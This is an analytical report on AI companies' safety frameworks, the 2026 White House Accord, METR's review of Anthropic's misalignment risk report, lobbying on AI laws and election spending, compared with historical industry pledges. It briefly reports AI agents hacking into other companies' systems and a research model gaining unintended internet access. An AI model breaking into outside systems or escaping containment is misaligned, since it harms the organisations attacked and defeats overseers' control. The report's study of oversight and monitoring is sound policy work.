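Anthropic made the biggest change. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels based on those of biology laboratories, and the company promised to stop scaling up if it could not meet the requirements of the next level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower statement that it would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders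 would review.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were racing ahead. If the most careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. The company also said that scientists could not yet clearly tell whether some models had crossed a threshold, and that it could not meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

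Chris Painter of METR replied that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The group cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise and hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause but made it conditional on rivals doing the same, which would have given them an offer to accept or refuse. On the public evidence, Anthropic did not break the promise but withdrew it before it was tested, since the company had never announced that a model met the condition for a pause.

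OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion from these areas and said it would handle that risk through its usage rules instead. The revised framework still included a promise to halt development at the critical level if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

OpenAI also attached conditions to the new clause about rivals. It said it would relax a requirement only after confirming that the overall risk had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that holding back a model protects people less once a similar one is available. If several companies adopt the same clause, however, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, pointed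 out that the revision also cut back a promise to test customised versions of its models, without listing the change.

Google similarly argued that the public gains little if one company protects the weights of a dangerous model while others leave theirs easy to steal. This is a good reason to seek a common rule, but a weaker reason for Google to do less, since protecting its own weights still leaves thieves with one fewer target.

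A promise not to release dangerous models mattered more for Meta because, until recently, it let anyone download the weights of its main models, and published weights cannot be recalled. Meta promised to limit access to a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk. But it counted a model as high-risk or critical only if the model contributed enough to a specified catastrophic outcome, and a critical model had to "uniquely enable" that outcome. Meta argued that this approach focused its efforts on new dangers, but it also let the company discount a danger if other tools already made the same attack possible.

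### Promises kept and pauses taken

Companies have also followed their frameworks when doing so was inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections of its third safety level, including filters against help with biological weapons. The company had not established that the model needed these protections, but could no longer rule it out, and its policy called for caution in that case. Two months later OpenAI also treated ChatGPT Agent as high-risk in biology, without definite proof that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

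Both companies took the promised action on time and told the public, and both probably would have used weaker safeguards without a framework. But neither had to give up a product. Anthropic also met a standard that it had just made easier. About a week before the release, it revised its policy so that the third level no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week stop to some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.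 It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop while its competitors continue, which many people had doubted, but not that a framework will make a company stop. The September pause followed a containment failure, and OpenAI itself decided when it had fixed the problem. An eleven-day pause is also a small sacrifice compared with stopping until researchers solve a difficult scientific problem, as Anthropic's original promise might have required.

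### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's new risk reports gave outsiders something to examine in place of its old promise to pause. In one, the company argued that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR published a review of this claim on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

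This came closer to outside verification than anything in the 2023 commitments. METR saw material that the public could not and published criticism that embarrassed Anthropic, which deserves credit for allowing this. But METR could not order Anthropic to change anything. The reassurance also will not last long, because it depends on the models' limited capabilities, which will protect people less as models get stronger.

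### The four layers of the White House Accord

The companies signed the White House Accord after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections were five weeks away. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

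The administration already had another voluntary arrangement with the industry. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a White House meeting in August had produced a framework for government review of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. In October the administration had still not released the text, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out.

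Trump posted the White House Accord online, so its contents are public. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially around cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
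2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company "partners" with an independent organisation that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

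The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

Some early news reports, including Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), said that companies "must" establish the four layers. The agreement itself uses the softer "should", as summarised in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On its own, "should" could express no more than an opinion about good practice. But the document ends by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it, so a company that ignored the layers could hardly claim that it had never promised them.

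Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement states no consequences for a company that does nothing, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted, and nobody has the job of deciding whether a company has complied. Trump said at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

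The companies are also not required to publish their auditors' findings. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but the reports go to the board, so the public has to trust the directors. Auditors who check whether controls work "as intended" are also applying a standard the company set, so a company with undemanding controls could pass. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

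The companies promised to fix problems, but none of the agreement's four layers commits them to pause training or withhold a model. In this respect, the agreement is weaker than the frameworks that several signatories had already published.

The second and fourth layers depend on how much authority the people involved have. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI staff had warned about safety months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems, and that executives had dismissed the warnings. The second layer's team would help only if executives could not ignore it in the same way. Independent directors also have limited power at some of these companies. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the board.

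The people involved disagreed about how much the agreement had settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Basu writes that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as finished. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the agreement as "in many ways a positive step" but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open.

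### The first deadlines

The September document contained no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on five dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement. The table also shows what each company can still decide for itself.

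| Layer | What the company agreed to do | Deadline | Still up to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timetable | 31 December 2026 | How fast to proceed |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | What the standards require |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The team's size and powers |
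| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire, what to show them and when they report |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether to publish the results |

The dates make the pledge easier to check. In January, anyone can ask the six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and any that have not will have missed a deadline they accepted weeks earlier. The companies have also agreed to announce the roadmap, so its absence would be obvious.

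The last commitment is looser than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's statement that companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January. A company that tried and failed to arrange the meeting would still have met the commitment. Stan points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies are due to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may at first have little to audit against. A good auditor could use that month to push for stricter standards, if the company listened.

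As of 6 December the pledges were still voluntary and none of the deadlines had passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies will keep them. It will also be hard to tell how much the agreement has changed their conduct. Anthropic had an outside review of its risk report six weeks before it agreed to hire an auditor, and OpenAI had already adopted new safety reviews of its own. Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) may be the most informative cases because they started with less outside scrutiny. If either appoints an auditor with real access to its models and publishes what the auditor finds, the agreement will probably be part of the reason.

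## What AI companies have lobbied for and against

An AI company can keep all its safety pledges and still lobby to defeat a law that would require the same conduct. Few large developers publicly oppose all regulation. On each law, they differ in what they asked legislators to remove, what they proposed instead, and whether they supported the final bill.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the company had meanwhile been asking European officials for lighter rules, based on documents Time obtained from the European Commission.

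The draft AI Act placed its strictest duties, such as human oversight, on "high-risk" AI. In June 2022 OpenAI staff told Commission officials they feared that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. That September the company sent a seven-page white paper. The table compares the white paper's main requests with the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

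| What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves | Did not treat them as high-risk; gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties |
| Drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass as human-made | Left the amendment out |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exempted systems that merely assist a human decision |

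OpenAI also wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to reassess it, which would have benefited both safety and the company.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but its lobbying may not have caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a risky use, not on those that build general-purpose models. The Parliament's text was only a negotiating position. The law the EU adopted in 2024 kept an exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision, but it put duties on the makers of general-purpose models, including safety testing for the most powerful ones.

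In the white paper, OpenAI described at length the safeguards it had adopted voluntarily and called its approach "industry-leading", then asked officials to keep its systems out of the strictest category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised this as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI said that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Whatever the company intended, it was using voluntary measures to argue for a weaker law.

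In November 2023, after lobbying by the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. The final EU AI Act did not include this proposal.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train and let the state sue developers over catastrophes. Most of the large companies opposed it.

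OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate such risks instead. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, and that leaving California would not exempt a company because the bill covered anyone doing business there. Google and Meta also objected. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download, since they could be liable for what other people did with them.

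Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to punish developers after a catastrophe rather than sue them beforehand over weak safety plans, and it opposed creating a new regulator. In August Wiener dropped the regulator and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and removed most of the state's power to seek fines before any harm occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said the decision was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill.

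Anthropic's objections to the bill are more believable than OpenAI's because Anthropic proposed changes and then partly supported a version that included them. But Anthropic also lobbied to weaken the bill, and it did not fully endorse it even after getting much of what it asked for.

People inside the companies disagreed about the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI developers signed a letter in September urging Newsom to approve it. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them.

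### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law, but that the bill would legally require practices that it and its main rivals already followed.

In August, OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety-testing agreement with the federal government. The final law has a narrower provision, which lets companies meet its incident-reporting duty through a federal standard if the state accepts that standard as equivalent. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI praised this path towards aligning state and federal rules, and Meta called the law a positive step.

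An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. A year later, the signers of the White House Accord promised to use outside auditors, though no law required them to.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by Meta and IBM, campaigned against it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also criticised the bill, warning that smaller companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly, disputed this because it covered only developers that spent very large sums on training.

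Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreement removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and called for a federal law. Over two years, the bills had shifted from imposing liability for disasters towards requiring companies to publish plans and report incidents, and the companies had become much more supportive of them.

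### The EU code that Meta refused to sign

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers show that they complied with the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act. Google said it still feared that the Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting in particular to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

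Meta's refusal shows less hostility to regulation than it may appear to, because the company is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies. A company that refuses a code it doesn't intend to follow is also more honest than one that signs and does little, as some members of Responsible Care and the Network Advertising Initiative did. But Meta had promised in Seoul to publish its safety framework, when nobody could penalise it for failing to, and declined to sign the code when a regulator was going to use the promises.

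### Overriding the states

In March 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on AI policy. OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, without creating any national safety rules to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to do the same. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times as "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted a federal law requiring companies to publish their safety practices, and was willing to let it replace state laws on the subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

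Supporters tried again that autumn to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but failed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December that regulation by individual states would bring the industry to a halt. Later that month Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The 2026 proposals offered more in return for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden state laws, but it would have legally required developers to take reasonable care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic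 Risks* (2026) reports that senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting this requirement.

Supporters of preemption usually argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The argument has some merit, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. But so far the two main state laws on frontier AI are similar, partly because New York rewrote its own to resemble California's. In 1965, cigarette makers accepted a mild warning label in exchange for Congress blocking stricter state and federal rules. The House ban on state AI rules would have given AI companies similar protection without requiring a concession from them.

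### The Illinois bills

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, a bill that would limit AI developers' liability for catastrophes, such as an event that killed at least 100 people or caused $1 billion of damage. A developer could avoid liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published the required safety documents.

OpenAI supported the bill, saying in April that this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and backed another Illinois bill that would have outside auditors assess developers' safety plans.

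OpenAI supported SB 3444, but the bill would have replaced a stronger rule. Under ordinary negligence law, a company can be liable for carelessness even if it meant no harm, and courts can hold it to its competitors' safety practices. For the worst disasters, SB 3444 would have protected a company from negligence claims if it had published a safety plan, even if a more careful developer would have acted differently.

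Anthropic's opposition to limiting liability was consistent with its 2024 letter, which asked California to rely on penalties after a disaster. A company that wants regulators to stay out until harm occurs has little reason to object to paying for it afterwards. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements before a disaster and penalties after one, and then supported a limit on liability.

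### Money for lobbyists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. This was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million of their own money on lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

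These figures don't show what the companies asked for, because federal disclosures list subjects and bills but a company does not have to say which side it took. Nvidia also has a large interest in export controls on its chips, and all three companies want government contracts. The total leaves out bigger spenders such as Meta, which reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024 alone, though that covered many subjects besides AI.

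The companies' lobbying spending is small compared with what is at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). As in the earlier hypothetical example, lobbying pays for itself even if it makes an expensive law only slightly less likely. The American Action Forum, a non-profit cited by POGO, counts at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress and classes about half as aimed at reducing harm.

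### Super PACs on both sides

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, while Public First favors stronger safeguards. Each has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. The table separates the main companies' money from that of executives and investors.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
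|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First's non-profit arm | $20 million, announced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei | Personal | A super PAC favouring AI safeguards | $1 million |
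| Meta | Company | Its own super PACs for state elections | About $65 million planned by February 2026 |

It is not always clear whether a donation came from a person or their company. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) attributes $50 million to Andreessen and Horowitz, while *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists their venture capital firm as the donor. Brockman gave his own money, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found Leading the Future. OpenAI's staff evidently connected Brockman's donations with the company, because their protests helped persuade him to withdraw a second $25 million donation. Ron Conway, another investor who donated, came to regret it, according to a colleague.

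Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that Anthropic's gift could be used only to educate the public about policy. But a gift that pays for education can free other donors' money for elections, so the restriction matters less than it seems to. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported a personal donation by Amodei in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. His donation had the same general aim as the company's.

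Safety campaigners also had substantial funding from other sources. AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million by mid-October, according to Curi (2026) in *AI safety money floods into political races*. The donors included researchers at AI companies, whose views sometimes differed from their employers'. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million.

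*The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) counts $27.9 million of spending by PACs that favour light regulation and $44.4 million by PACs that favour safety or oppose the industry. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety non-profit and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Another tracker, cited by Stan, puts the combined total at $79 million instead of $72.3 million. Campaign Legal Center's figure is higher, at over $180 million, because it counts gifts to industry-affiliated groups, including some that don't disclose their donors, and combines company and personal money.

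Leading the Future's accounts are hard to follow. It launched with about $100 million, some of it only promised, and finished the campaign with just over $20 million after reporting far less than $80 million in election spending. Sledge (2026) analysed its filings for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

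### What the election money bought

Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them.

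For the general election, the network mostly backed candidates in safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

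Groups opposing the industry had better results. Gage reports that all eleven candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and another new group, Tomorrow Together, lost. But Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. A group that opposed Republicans in close races would have done well whatever voters thought about AI.

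White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That count combines two industries, so it doesn't measure how AI money performed on its own. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people cited other issues, including the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for a group that favours regulation and might have been expected to claim the victory, but they think it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results.

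One purpose of a large political fund is to frighten candidates who never become targets. Election results also don't measure this effect, and nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to propose. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor, told Curi that he began giving to candidates open to regulation because he feared that politicians would stay silent about AI.

### The Warner bill

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks on a bipartisan bill had already stalled. Warner said his bill was "as pared down as possible". It would have required access to models before release and created a safety board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards.

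Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting. He complained about the board's powers and said that any federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He was working on another bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He also said Congress should not legislate hastily, a complaint that had some basis because the bill he blocked did not yet have a number. The Senate never voted, so nobody knows whether the bill had a majority.

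Roll Call's report does not link any company to Cruz's objection. Cruz had favoured federal preemption for at least two years, so he did not need a company to prompt him. The same day, after meeting the technology executives and Trump, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, declined to commit to any legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its internal and external reviews. The companies' pledge, the White House Accord, gave him something to cite when reporters asked about laws. This is how a voluntary pledge can forestall binding rules, though Johnson might have declined without it, and his remarks don't prove that the signers intended this effect.

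Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies nearing huge stock market listings would voluntarily put safety before profit. Not all Republicans opposed mandatory rules. Josh Hawley called the same day for compulsory testing before release. Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the elections, according to Belmore.

### Do the companies' explanations hold up?

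Some AI companies support binding rules, but the timing of their support matters. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while legislators could still reject it and businesses opposed to the bill were lobbying them to do so. A company risks much less by praising a law after the governor has signed it, as OpenAI and Meta did with SB 53. Their praise shows that they could accept the law, but not that they helped to pass it.

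A company can also oppose one bill without opposing regulation, and SB 1047 had thoughtful critics outside the industry. But OpenAI's preference for federal law is less convincing because in March 2025 it asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, rather than asking states to wait for a specific federal standard. Google's request to preempt state laws raises the same problem, although both companies later signed the EU's code and so accepted closer supervision there.

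Support for rules can be self-interested too. In October 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its competitors. Anthropic does gain when rivals have to pay for safety work it already does, and its reputation for caution helps it attract customers and staff. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the law would do little to hold back small competitors, and Google and Meta could easily afford to comply. A law can also benefit both the public and the company that supports it, as DuPont's support for limits on CFCs showed.

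A better criticism of Anthropic is about what the laws it has backed require. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training on the grounds that competitors would continue, which is also an argument for a law that would make every developer pause under the same conditions. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic welcomed, mainly require companies to publish and report information, and neither would make anyone pause. The Illinois audit bill went further, but it concerned checking safety plans, not pausing. On this evidence, Anthropic has been the most consistent supporter of binding rules among the six signers of the White House Accord, but it has mostly supported rules that would place little burden on it.

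Meta has fought more of these rules than the other companies and spent the most company money on elections, yet it called SB 53 a positive step. Musk supported the strictest of the California bills, but his company xAI accepted only part of the EU's code. Nvidia sells chips to the other signers, and most of these laws cover it only as a developer of models, so its relative silence on them is weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

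The table gives the six signers' positions on the main laws. A dash means the company took no prominent public position. All six also joined the Seoul commitments of 2024, and all but xAI made the White House commitments of 2023.

| Company | State bills | EU rules | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; welcomed SB 53 and the RAISE Act after they were signed; backed the Illinois limit on liability | Sought a lighter AI Act; signed the code | Sought relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation |
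| Anthropic | Sought to narrow SB 1047, then leaned towards it; backed SB 53; criticised the RAISE Act, then welcomed the amended law; opposed the Illinois limit on liability | Signed the code | Opposed the ten-year ban; would let a federal transparency law replace state ones |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Sought a lighter AI Act; signed the code with reservations | Sought it for frontier models |
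| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; called SB 53 a positive step after it was signed | Refused to sign the code | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |
| xAI | Musk backed SB 1047 | Signed only the safety and security chapter | — |
| Nvidia | — | — | Huang opposed state-by-state regulation |

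## What separated the pledges that held, and how AI pledges compare

Companies or their trade associations lobbied in every earlier industry, whether or not their pledges held, so other differences must explain at least some of the results. The table compares ten of the pledges on the factors most likely to matter.

| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Precision | Who checked and judged | Sanction | Threat of law | Firms and shared reputation | What the lobbying aimed at | Outcome |
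|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette advertising code, 1964 | Moderate; high for low-tar brands | Detailed | An administrator the companies hired | $100,000 charges, but firms could leave | High until 1965 | Nine; shared | Blocking advertising rules | Firms began leaving after two years |
| Responsible Care, 1988 | Low for accidents, higher for emissions | Vague | The companies; outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, never used | High after Bhopal | Over 100; strongly shared | Plant security and chemical safety laws | Fewer accidents, no clear gain on emissions |
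| DuPont on CFCs, 1975 | High until about 1986 | Vague | DuPont | None | Rose and fell | One | Limits on CFCs, until 1986 | Kept in 1988 |
| European carmakers, 1998 | High | Exact for the industry, not for each firm | Governments | None | Stated, but distant | The main makers; weakly shared | Weaker CO2 limits | Missed, with about 70% of the cut made |
| British salt targets, 2006 | Low if rivals cut too | Exact | A public agency | Bad publicity | High | Dozens, named individually | Nutrition labels | Large cuts in some foods |
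| Responsibility Deal, 2011 | Low | Mixed | The companies | None | Low | Dozens, named individually | Nutrition labels | No salt recipe changes traced to it |
| Network Advertising Initiative, 2000 | Moderate | Fairly detailed | A contractor, later its own staff | Weak at first | Fell in 2001, rose from 2007 | Twelve at first; little public notice | A privacy law | Collapsed, then revived |
| Do Not Track, 2012 | High after Microsoft's default | Dated, but with a disputed meaning | Nobody in practice | FTC action, never used | Moderate | Most large advertising firms | A Do Not Track law | Never met |
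| INPO, 1979 | Moderate; customers paid | Detailed | INPO, alongside the NRC | Peer pressure, insurance | High | Every utility; strongly shared | Fewer federal inspections (2025) | Better performance, cause uncertain |
| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Moderate for brands | Detailed on repairs, vague on funding | Independent engineers and arbitrators | Damages | Low, but public pressure was high | Over 200 brands; strongly shared | Ending the inspections (factory owners) | Most repairs made, many late |

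### Cheap to keep or expensive to leave

Specific pledges could still fail. The carmakers missed a numerical target, and the cigarette companies abandoned a code that set a minimum age for models in their advertisements. Precision mainly helps outsiders notice a failure, as the European Commission did with the carmakers before it proposed a law.

A threatened law was not enough either. Advertisers missed their deadline while a senator was still pressing for a Do Not Track law. The cigarette code included a large penalty, but Lorillard avoided it by leaving the code.

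Some of the more successful pledges cost companies little to keep. Food companies could cut salt gradually while their competitors did the same, and chemical companies avoided heavy losses by preventing explosions. By 1988 DuPont expected substitutes to sell for several times the price of CFCs. Restraint can even be profitable. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King describes fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, who lowered their own catch limits and ended up with higher profits and a healthier fishery.

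Other pledges were hard to abandon. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance, and a brand that broke the Bangladesh Accord could face arbitration. These pledges are more likely to have changed what companies did, because companies often take easy steps without a pledge. The Responsibility Deal required little of its members, and its evaluators credited it with none of the planned changes to the salt content of recipes.

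Ten pledges are too few to establish a general rule. The table has seven possible explanations for ten outcomes, so a pattern could easily appear by chance. Anyone who grades the cost of an old pledge also already knows how it turned out, which could bias the grade. The cases overlap too, since many of the same food companies and advertising firms appear twice. The argument about pledges that are expensive to abandon rests almost entirely on INPO and the Bangladesh Accord. The cases are more useful for ruling out simple claims. For example, a precise target that was missed is enough to show that precision does not guarantee success, though the sample is too small to measure how much precision helps.

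### Evidence from programmes with many members

Lenox reports that he and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes, using more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper, to see whether dirtier or cleaner firms were more likely to join. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, a pattern called adverse selection, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another.

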